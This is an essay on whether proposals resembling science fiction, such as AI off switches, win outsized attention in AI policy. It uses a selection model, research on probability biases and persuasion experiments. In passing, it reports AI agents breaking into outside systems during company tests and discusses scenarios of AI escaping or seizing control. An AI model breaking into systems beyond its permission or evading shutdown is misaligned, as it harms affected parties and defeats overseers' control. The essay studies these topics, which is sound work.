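# Science-fiction imagery and the choice of AI policy proposals

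## What does it mean to choose a policy because it sounds like the future?

AI policy consists of the laws, budgets, standards and company rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Legislators, companies, academics and campaigners all propose policies. Some of their proposals resemble scenes from films and novels, such as an off switch for a machine that is out of control, legal personhood for robots, human minds joined to computers, and a guaranteed income for everyone once machines do the work. Members of the US Congress included the off switch in bills in 2026.

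A proposal's resemblance to science fiction is not evidence for or against it. But the resemblance may affect how many people hear of the proposal, repeat it and endorse it, so that a government ends up debating it mainly because it was already familiar. Fiction also reaches officials directly. According to Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* (2020), policymakers use fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI, and the futurists who supply them draw on simulations, war games and science fiction.

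### Terms

Suppose the lunch queue at a school is too long, and a parent says this is because one person serves all the food. Her claim about what the problem is and what causes it is a *diagnosis*. She asks the school to buy a serving robot. The robot is a *remedy*, the action a proposal recommends against the diagnosed problem. An *alternative* is another remedy for the same diagnosis, such as hiring a second server. Leaving present policy as it is, which here means putting up with the queue, always counts as an alternative too. If the parent tells the school board that the queue is too long and the school therefore needs a robot, she has made a *bundled proposal*, which presents a diagnosis with one remedy as if accepting the diagnosis settled the choice of remedy. Board members who agree about the queue may then seem to have agreed about the robot as well.

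*Image fit* is how closely a proposal matches pictures of the future familiar from fiction and futurism. The robot has high image fit, while the second server has none. Image fit is different from novelty, since the robot servant has been a stock figure for about a century. It also depends on the audience, so researchers measuring it would have to ask people what a proposal reminds them of, preferably before telling them how well it works.

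A proposal gets *attention* through coverage, debate and sponsorship, and it gets *adoption* when it becomes law, budget or practice. In the school example, the local newspaper photographs the robot, but the school adopts the other proposal and hires the second server. Introducing a bill counts as attention because it is a form of sponsorship.

In AI policy, the most debated proposals can differ widely from the ones that become law. Regulation of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, had been at the forefront of state and federal debate for several years, but *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) found only one state, Illinois, about to enact a frontier safety law that year. By Brennen's count, US state legislators introduced more than 100 bills in the first half of 2026 on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners, and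 enacted 14. Over the same months, states enacted at least six laws restricting how health insurers use AI, a subject few films cover.

The *merit* of a proposal is how much good it would do if adopted, compared with its alternatives. In *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals*, the economist Robin Hanson separates merit from the chance of adoption, and thinks analysts have better tools for judging merit. He also gives an example of a picture without a proposal. Respondents to his polls rated one scenario, in which genetic selection for fertility changes the course of a culture, as the fifth most likely of sixteen and the second easiest to influence. Hanson could not find a plausible proposal in it, because details of DNA that nobody yet knows or can do much about already seem to determine its chances.

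### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that image fit works as a selection effect. Few of the many competing proposals get noticed, and those that match familiar images of the future get noticed more than their merit warrants. Even sensible reporters, donors and legislators could produce this effect just by remembering vivid proposals a little more often than dull ones, perhaps through what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls good-story bias.

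Many AI policy proposals compete for attention. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, according to *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, from the legislative tracker MultiState.ai. They had introduced 634 the year before. The 2026 sessions brought more than 1,500 in 45 states, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and Bullis (2026) reported dozens more in Congress in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. No newspaper could cover them all. The sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) modeled how problems compete for scarce public attention when each arena of debate has a finite "carrying capacity" and a constant need for drama. Their model concerns problems, but remedies plausibly compete in much the same way.

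A need for drama is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but does not establish it. A futuristic proposal can become famous for other reasons, three of which are strong enough to count as rival explanations.

A proposal may get attention simply because it is better than its alternatives. In that case, people who compare remedies side by side should rank them as the press does, attention should fall when a trial goes badly, and a change of wording should make little difference. If the proposal gets attention because it fits a science-fiction image, then describing it in duller words should reduce that attention, even though its effects are the same. Researchers can test this directly by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of one policy.

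A proposal may spread because somebody who gains from it pays to promote it. Money, lobbying and staff time that come before the coverage would suggest this, as would a sponsor who does equally well with dull proposals. A vivid proposal that spreads without any organized backer would count against this explanation. But a sponsor with a good publicist will pick the vivid version on purpose, and then both the sponsor's interests and the proposal's fit with science-fiction imagery help it spread.

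Fourteen states legislated about companion chatbots within six months. Legislators had practical reasons to choose the subject, which offer a plainer explanation than the familiarity of artificial friends in films. Brennen points out that President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which threatened state AI laws with federal challenge, exempted state rules on child safety. This gave legislators of both parties a reason to choose a subject on which their laws would survive. They could also build on two 2025 statutes, from California and New York. But Brennen thinks the subject would probably have drawn a good deal of attention anyway.

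A **focusing event** is a sudden, visible incident that puts a problem on the political agenda. Scientists' warnings about global warming attracted little public notice until the heat and drought of the summer of 1988. Attention caused by such an event should jump on a particular date and later fade. It should also rise for every remedy to the problem, including dull ones. If image fit matters too, the cinematic remedy should gain more than the others after the same incident.

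In real episodes, these explanations usually overlap. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which a researcher's public resignation from the AI company Anthropic went viral, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and AI companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. A debate about slowing AI development then dominated US technology policy. The incidents were focusing events, the companies had commercial interests in how any slowdown was arranged, the warnings may well have been right, and a machine escaping its laboratory is one of the best-known images in science fiction. We can't tell from the attention alone which of these four explanations accounts for it. Nor did adoption simply follow attention. Company executives signed a voluntary accord with the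 president, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

The clearest evidence that people chose a policy because it sounds like the future would come from comparing two proposals that share a diagnosis of the problem, a sponsor and a date, and differ only in how much they resemble science fiction. Such pairs are rare outside experiments.

### A model of selection

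A small model with invented numbers gives an idea of how much image fit could matter. Imagine 1,000 proposals, each with a score for merit, M, and a score for fit, F. Both are standard normal scores: the average is zero, about two thirds of proposals lie between −1 and 1, and only about one in forty exceeds 2. The scores are also independent, so that knowing a proposal's fit tells an observer nothing about its merit. The attention a proposal gets is

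wF + (1 − w)M

where w, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight of fit. At w = 0 only merit counts and at w = 1 only fit does. The 100 proposals with the most attention are the winners, and the question is how good they are on average.

When w = 0, attention and merit are the same thing, so the winners are the best tenth by merit. The top tenth of a standard normal score averages 1.755. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2020) lists this figure in a table for plant and animal breeders.

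When fit also counts, the winners are still the top tenth by attention, but attention is now an imperfect guide to merit. How imperfect depends on the correlation between the two. Merit contributes (1 − w) to attention. The spread of attention as a whole (its standard deviation) is √(w² + (1 − w)²), because the variances of independent scores add up. Dividing merit's contribution by the total spread gives the correlation, and multiplying by 1.755 gives the answer:

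average merit of the winners = 1.755 × (1 − w) / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

At w = 0.8, for instance, the correlation is 0.2 divided by √0.68, or 0.243, so the gain in merit is 1.755 times 0.243, or 0.43. Breeders use the same rule. In Walsh's version, the gain from selection equals the intensity of selection times its accuracy times the spread of the trait. Here the intensity is 1.755, the accuracy is the correlation, and the spread of merit is 1.

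| Weight of fit (w) | Average merit of winners | Average fit of winners | Winners of below-average merit, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 1.70 | 33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.76 | 50 |

When image fit has little weight (w = 0.2), the noticed proposals are nearly as good as when they are selected by merit alone. Evidence that pictures have *some* influence on attention would therefore not be enough to show serious harm. The loss becomes serious when fit weighs as much as merit or more, and at w = 0.8 a third of the noticed proposals are worse than the average of all proposals.

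Tougher competition does not fix this. If only one proposal in a hundred gets noticed, the intensity is 2.665 in Walsh's table, and with w = 0.8 the average merit of the winners rises to just 0.65. Discarding the worse half of the proposals on merit alone and picking at random from the rest would give a higher average of 0.80.

The larger loss may be the proposals that nobody hears about. At w = 0.8, a proposal of average fit needs a merit score of about 5.3 to reach the top tenth, and fewer than one proposal in ten million scores that high.

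#### Why the winners mislead

Under this model, studying only famous proposals can be misleading. When w = 0.5, a proposal's merit and fit must add up to at least 1.81 for it to be among the winners. A proposal with a merit of 2 gets in even if its fit is slightly below average, whereas one with a merit of 0 needs a fit of at least 1.81. The cutoff removes every proposal that is weak on both scores, so low merit tends to come with high fit among those that remain.

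Merit and fit are uncorrelated among all the proposals, and neither score affects the other, but in a very large population their correlation among the winners is about −0.71. *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, an online companion to a statistics textbook by Richard McElreath, simulates the same effect with 200 grant proposals, scored independently for newsworthiness and trustworthiness. Among the 20 with the highest totals, the correlation was −0.77. McElreath calls this the selection-distortion effect; its older name is Berkson's paradox.

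A list of well-known AI proposals can't show whether cinematic proposals are generally weaker than dull ones, because the dull ones had to be good to become well known. A fair test has to include the proposals that went unnoticed, so complete lists of introduced bills are more useful than lists of headlines.

#### What the model leaves out

The formula omits interests and focusing events, though each could be added as a term. In Hilgartner and Bosk's account, links between arenas make attention self-reinforcing, so that a hearing leads to coverage and the coverage to another hearing. A small early advantage in fit could therefore grow into a large one. The formula also represents merit as a single number, but people who agree about a policy's effects can still disagree about whether it is good.

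The most questionable assumption is that a proposal's fit with science-fiction imagery is unrelated to its merit, since an image can be popular because it is apt. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (Issues in Science and Technology), Ed Finn argues that people think better about the future when they can feel it. He also repeats science fiction writers' old point that good stories foresee the traffic jam as well as the automobile. If so, a writer may already have thought through some of the consequences of a proposal that resembles a good story.

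This changes the numbers a good deal. If fit and merit have a correlation of r across all proposals, the average merit of the winners becomes

1.755 × (1 − w + rw) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2rw(1 − w))

With w = 0.8 and r = 0.5, the result is 1.15 instead of 0.43, and choosing by the picture is a tolerable shortcut. The correlation could also be negative, for instance because stories need drama and many good remedies have none. With r = −0.3, the chosen proposals score −0.09, slightly worse than the average proposal.

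Nobody has measured r for AI policy, and it could differ between diagnoses and remedies. The traffic jam in Finn's example is a diagnosis. The novel may persuade a reader that cars will clog the city, but the reader still has to choose between a wider road, a toll and a bus lane.

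## Why would a vivid picture of the future persuade people?

A novel about a city choked with cars could make a reader think such a future is likely, and could also make her favor whatever the characters do about it. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several explanations for the first effect. These explanations mostly concern how people judge probabilities, so extending them to how people choose remedies takes some guesswork.

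### Added detail

Each detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true, because each detail can turn out wrong. Under the *conjunction rule* of probability theory, the probability that A and B both happen can't exceed the probability that A happens. For example, a kitchen fire that starts in the toaster can't be more likely than a kitchen fire of any kind.

People often judge a combination of two things to be more probable than one of them alone, which is impossible. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described an imaginary woman named Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. They attributed this error, the *conjunction fallacy*, to *representativeness*,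 the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a mental picture. Linda sounds like a feminist and nothing like a bank teller, so adding feminism to the description improves the match while lowering the probability.

In another experiment, closer to policy, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The forecasters rated the invasion and suspension together more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

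| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and they suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 | 3.1% |

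The averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating. The flood estimates come from a separate sample of 245 students. In all three pairs, the extra detail is a cause of the ending. Tversky and Kahneman think that people can't help considering how likely the ending would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate for the whole story. They suspect the oil gap was smaller because a big fall in consumption already makes people think of prices. If so, a detail persuades most when people wouldn't have thought of it themselves.

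No forecaster saw both versions, so none gave contradictory estimates. Tversky and Kahneman defend this design as closer to ordinary life, where people seldom have the short version for comparison. But it doesn't show which group was wrong. Perhaps the forecasters who read the short version guessed too low because they didn't consider that an invasion could make relations collapse. The detailed scenario would then have corrected an oversight. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* makes a related argument, that the conjunction rule need not apply when people learn something from the scenario.

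Other critics blame the wording. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 of them broke the rule. When the students then had to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German, only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. In everyday speech "probable" can mean "plausible", and it isn't a mistake to call the longer story more plausible. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, discuss the similar idea that people are correctly judging something other than probability, such as how well the parts of a story fit together, but they think this idea has odd consequences of its own.

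The objection applies less to forecasters choosing percentages or to people placing bets. Tversky and Kahneman offered 125 students $25 if the sequence of colors they picked turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The instructions did not mention probability. 65% of the students picked a sequence that was just another option with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence looked more typical of a mostly green die, but it could win only if the shorter one did too.

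In a large replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) asked 1,032 people online how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. The average guess was about 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists." Changing the wording to "bank tellers and are feminists," so that nobody could read "and" as "or," made no difference. But the effect disappeared for James, an imaginary dropout from a family of artists. People guessed that 18 in 100 would be Republicans and 15 would be both Republicans and artists. *Broken Physics* also reports the effect among people who watched videos of physical scenes and judged what would happen.

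Tversky and Kahneman reduced errors on a question about heart attacks from 65% to 25% by asking "how many of the 100" instead of "what percentage." *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) pooled results from 3,276 participants and found that paying people for accuracy helps only a little. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026), thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characters but not about games with known odds. The high error rates also need some discounting, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors and warned that the results don't show how common such errors are. It still seems safe to conclude that detail can make a forecast more convincing, especially when it supplies a cause that the audience had not considered, as films often do.

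A remedy can be one of the details. By the same mechanism, "an AI seizes a power station in 2035, and an engineer stops it with a switch that the law required" should sound more likely than "engineers stop a dangerous AI in 2035," because the seizure explains why anyone needed the switch and the switch explains the rescue. A reader who believes the ending then has a reason to want the law, though this last step is conjecture. The bets show that the error can affect choices, but choosing between two color sequences is very different from choosing a law. A remedy that readers dislike might make the scenario less believable, through what psychologists call solution aversion.

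### Ease of recall

People also judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call *availability*. In one experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people each heard a list of well-known men and women in which either the men or the women were more famous. They wrongly thought that the more famous sex was also more numerous.

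Judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember. It fails when an example is memorable for another reason, such as being famous, dramatic or recent. A person who has just seen a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war may well think such a war is more likely, though the film contains no evidence about its likelihood.

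Drezner, who studies international relations, argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that history offers few cases of world-ending danger, and fewer still in which the danger came from a new technology, so experts and ordinary citizens alike turn to fiction to think about such dangers. He was responding to a cryptographer's complaint that part of the AI safety community had seen *The Terminator* too many times. One of his examples is a *Financial Times* essay on AI by the investor Ian Hogarth, who compared AI development to "gain-of-function" research, which deliberately alters viruses, and also drew on *Jurassic Park*.

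Drezner supports his argument with examples but no measurements. If he is right, people would rely less on films as real incidents accumulate. He wrote in 2023, three years before AI companies disclosed the break-ins by their agents. If journalists and legislators keep citing *The Terminator* just as often, a lack of historical examples can't fully explain why they do it.

Availability may apply to remedies more directly than added detail does. People have to recall remedies before they can compare them. Someone who asks what to do about a dangerous machine will probably remember the off switch before incident reporting or insurance rules, and may never consider the alternatives.

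But a remedy can be easy to remember without being attractive. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, an astronaut successfully disconnects the murderous computer HAL. In *Terminator 2*, the machine starts a nuclear war because its operators try to pull the plug. Both films bring the off switch to mind, but only *2001* makes using it look like a good idea. Availability therefore better explains why a remedy gets attention than why people approve of it, and its effect on approval is still speculative.

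### Good stories

Writers choose plots that entertain, so the films people remember are a slanted guide to the future. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that people whose sense of a realistic future comes from television, films and novels will tend to overrate scenarios that make good stories, which feel familiar, and to underrate dull ones. He calls this *good-story bias*. For example, the sudden extinction of humanity, without warning and without any successor, would make a tedious film, but it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat invading robots.

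Bostrom advises raising one's confidence in boring hypotheses and lowering it in dramatic ones. He thinks this would shift concern toward dangers that are hard to turn into a plot, and might increase the estimated danger overall. But he states the idea conditionally and offers no data on how films affect people's estimates. He calls research on risk perception messy. Some of the studies he cites found that the public exaggerates risks, while another found the public's estimates consistent with rational judgment.

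The bias doesn't justify dismissing a danger just because it has appeared in a film. Bostrom thought a conventional war between humans and robots of similar ability was extremely unlikely, and noted how common the idea was in the mass media. Yet he placed badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than people that pursues the wrong goal, fourth in a rough ranking of eleven possible causes of sudden extinction. Lowering an estimate to correct for the bias makes sense only for people whose confidence came from familiarity. An astronomer who has calculated that an asteroid will hit the Earth shouldn't lower her estimate because films have shown asteroid impacts.

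Asteroids also show how the bias might extend to remedies. Bostrom mentions two measures against them, intercepting the asteroid with a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb and giving more money to the organizations that map objects near the Earth. The rocket makes a better film, but it is useless unless somebody has spotted the asteroid in time. When Bostrom was writing, astronomers had cataloged only a small fraction of the dangerous ones. A voter who knew about asteroids from films might support the rocket and never think of the mapping. Bostrom did not make this claim himself, and the bias he described concerns how probable people think a scenario is.

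### Default assumptions

Availability and good-story bias both make a scenario seem more likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, worried about people who don't believe the film at all. According to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he coined the term *generalization from fictional evidence* in a 2003 talk. It means drawing conclusions about the real world from fiction.

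In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky observes that people who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films. But when he talked about building a very smart AI, they asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical precedent from another planet. Similarly, people have formed a stereotype of the Borg, the cold half-machine humans of *Star Trek*, even though no Borg exist. When they hear about brain implants, they think of the Borg and ask whether the future will contain them.

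Yudkowsky also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Someone in a discussion of brain-computer interfaces cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was defending the abilities of a person who didn't exist.

A story makes a poor starting point because its author can't leave anything uncertain. A forecaster can give one weapon a 30% chance and another 20%, but the hero has to carry a particular weapon onto the alien ship. Yudkowsky uses *bits* to measure the evidence needed to single out one future. Each bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities, so picking one future from 2¹⁰⁰ takes 100 bits. After 98 bits, four possibilities remain, each with a one in four chance. A person who begins by asking whether AI will put humans in capsules,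 as in *The Matrix*, is treating that future as one of the last four without the evidence to rule out the others. The figures are only illustrative, but even a skeptical discussion of the film can go wrong in this way, because it gives attention to a future that nobody had a reason to select.

This evidence is anecdotal, and Yudkowsky's conversations can't show how common the habit is. He also somewhat overstates his case when he says borrowed fictions do people's thinking for them. A novel may contain an argument that a reader can check without relying on the events of the story.

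Still, default assumptions seem the most plausible way for a film to favor a particular remedy. HAL's defeat depends on the computer being in one place, where an astronaut can reach it. A viewer who doesn't believe real computers resemble HAL might nonetheless assume that an AI system is in one place when discussing how to shut it down, and that assumption makes a switch look like the obvious answer. This too is conjecture. Yudkowsky describes how films steer people toward questions such as who will win, but he doesn't extend this to their choice of policy.

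### Long stories and many routes

Suppose a scenario has six necessary steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened. Every step is a good bet. The probability of the whole scenario is

0.8⁶ = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

so it probably won't happen. An audience that watches one likely event follow another has no occasion to multiply, and the story feels likelier than it is.

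The probability of each step should be estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. If the first of six steps has a probability of 0.8 but its occurrence raises the probability of each of the other five to 0.95, the probability of all six is 0.62. A skeptic who overlooks such connections can make nearly any future look impossible by dividing it into enough steps.

Now suppose that a danger could arrive by any of five independent routes, each with a probability of 0.1. The probability that it arrives by at least one of them is

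1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Someone could reasonably disbelieve each of the five stories and still be wrong to dismiss the danger. The total probability depends on whether the five routes are independent. It would be 0.1 if they always occurred together and 0.5 if no two could occur together.

People tend to get both kinds of calculation wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article describes an experiment in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets, and most chose the worse bet in each case. They preferred drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90% red (a probability of 0.48) to drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red (0.50). They also preferred that single draw to drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red (0.52). Tversky and Kahneman think people start from the probability of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and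 don't adjust it enough.

The same arithmetic applies to remedies. If a film has made one of the five routes famous and a government closes that route completely, the danger falls from 0.41 to 0.34. A duller remedy that halves the chance of every route would reduce it to 0.23. A person who can picture only the famous route will prefer the first remedy, because it removes all the danger she can picture. She would be right if the famous route had a probability of 0.3 and the other four had 0.03 each, since closing it would leave a danger of 0.11, while halving all five would leave 0.20. To know which remedy is better, she needs estimates for the other four routes too.

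A film of the six-step scenario usually places the remedy near the end, when the danger is on the screen. But halving the probability of any one step halves the probability of the whole scenario, from 0.26 to 0.13. Preventing an early step therefore gives the same protection as preventing a late one, and it may cost less.

Remedies also depend on a series of steps. An off switch might require that legislators pass the law, companies install the device, the device still works years later, somebody notices the danger, that person has the authority to act, and she acts in time. If each step had an 80% chance of success, the switch would work about one time in four.

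## Do stories about technology change what people and governments want?

Stories change people's beliefs and attitudes, usually by a modest amount. Researchers call this *narrative persuasion* and have run enough experiments to estimate its size. But few of the stories were about technology, and the experiments rarely asked people to compare remedies for a problem.

### How much a story persuades

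*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments on films, television series, radio dramas and podcasts. In 63 comparisons, one randomly chosen group watched or heard a story, while another received no message or an unrelated one. The stories moved people an average of 0.24 standard deviations toward the views they promoted. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to a position more favorable to the story's view than about 59% of that group.

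| What the researchers pooled | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| Outcomes measured at once | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Outcomes measured more than a day later | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| Laboratory experiments | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.46 |
| Field experiments | 0.11 | −0.08 to 0.30 |
| How important people think an issue is | 0.16 | −0.13 to 0.46 |

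People who see a film in ordinary life are more like the participants in field experiments, where the effect was about a third as large as in the laboratory and could be zero. The last row matters most for the hypothesis about attention, since a film might make people think a problem is urgent without changing their opinions. Only four studies measured this effect, too few to say whether it happens.

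The table seems to show that the effects last, but the early and late measurements come from different studies. Rahmani and colleagues note that in studies that measured both short-term and long-term effects, the effect almost always shrank. *Stories in Action*, a review, describes one exception, an experiment in which people read a kidnapping story that contained false claims. The claims weakened their true beliefs, and two weeks later they held the changed beliefs with more certainty.

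Older estimates were higher. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found a correlation of 0.19 between exposure to a story and attitudes that agreed with it, equivalent to roughly 0.39 standard deviations if the groups are equal in size.

A story has less of an advantage over a plain argument for the same view. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 experiments, nearly all on health, that compared the two directly. Stories were more persuasive by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and by 0.16 at follow-up, two months later on average. For fictional stories the later advantage was only 0.08, which could be due to chance. Shen, Sheer and Li (2015), in *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, found a significant effect for audio and video but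 not for print. In their own smaller set of direct comparisons, Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between stories and other messages. They suggest that stories' main strength may be that people want to watch them. If so, a vivid proposal gains mostly by reaching more people, and a dull explanation would persuade its readers nearly as well.

Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018), in *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, showed people conspiracy-themed television and found that it didn't make them believe in conspiracies. However, *Narrative influence on support of a public policy* reports an experiment on nuclear power in the Netherlands in which two different technology stories raised contributions to a public good by the same average amount. The details of the plot therefore seemed to matter little, though one of the stories was less effective among people who found its main character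 manipulative.

### Killer robots

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots." News outlets illustrate the subject with pictures from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons complain that this frightens the public into favoring a ban.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the complaint on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results on the website Good Authority. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots." They also asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their views on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterward.

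Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons.

The link between watching many films and opposing the weapons doesn't show that the films caused the opposition, because people who already distrust machines may choose to watch films about machines going wrong. The order of the questions was random, so the stronger reaction among devoted viewers is better evidence of cause, though a result in a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. The null results concern only the effect of reminding people of the films. Nearly all Americans already know what a Terminator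 is, so a survey can't measure what they would think if the films had never existed.

In an earlier survey, Carpenter also found that support for a ban campaign didn't depend on whether she called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or described it neutrally. But she thought the name did affect how the media covered the campaign. This would fit with familiar images attracting attention without changing whether people support a ban.

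The arguments people hear about autonomous weapons affect their support more than the name does. Michael Horowitz reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), a reply to Carpenter, that public support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. Telling people that a weapon is necessary gives them a reason to accept it, whereas calling it a "killer robot" adds little to what they already imagine.

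### Headlines and scenarios about AI

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often say that these stories distract people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group except the control group read five news headlines with short introductions, which described AI as a threat to humanity, as a source of present harms such as bias and misinformation, or as beneficial. The control group read nothing.

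The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was borderline after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the third, the rating rose by 0.11, which was not statistically significant. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

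This is good evidence against distraction in individual readers, but distraction could still happen in a legislature. A committee with one free afternoon can't hold hearings on both dangers, even though a survey respondent can rate both 8 out of 10. Hilgartner and Bosk described this kind of competition for limited space. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies in their second experiment, but their article reports only the results about risks.

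*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, narrates month by month how companies might build superhuman AI and lose control of it. Nobody appears to have tested its effect on readers in a randomized experiment. The closest evidence comes from studies of other alarming material.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and questioned them before and after. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as less positive. They also became less confident that testing, one of the less dramatic remedies, can make AI safe. It was unclear whether they became more worried about losing control of AI. This part of the study had no comparison group. The question about society was the same both times, but the questions about testing and control were different before and after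 the reading, so some of the apparent change in those answers could come from the questions.

The main experiment in the same study varied only the language. Another 718 people read about chatbots or recommendation systems, in text that either did or didn't describe the software in human terms. One version said that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them." When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favored little or no effect on all but one of the outcomes. Participants had to read the text, so the experiment can't show whether describing the software in human terms would have attracted more readers.

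A talk can produce larger changes, at least with a sympathetic audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the probability that AI would destroy or permanently disempower humanity, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The average rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. The audience had chosen to come, there was no control group, and Soares had co-written the book and given the talk. Experts may be hard to persuade in general. AI experts who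 read articles on safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) showed a slight, inconclusive increase in concern.

Extinction may also be a poor theme for recruiting supporters. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for moving them to act, while jobs and children were the strongest. If resemblance to a film were enough to win support, existential risk should have ranked closer to the top.

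#### When a distant danger feels close

A story might affect readers more if it is about their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps people write about their own lives in an imagined future. In one experiment, 894 Americans either wrote about how a cyberattack on satellites would disrupt their day, read an expert-written story about such an attack, or wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

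Writing the personal story raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading the experts' story did, and by 0.67 more than unrelated writing did. The difference suggests that reading the experts' story raised support by only about 0.13 more than unrelated writing. Reading a published scenario like *AI 2027* is much like reading the experts' story.

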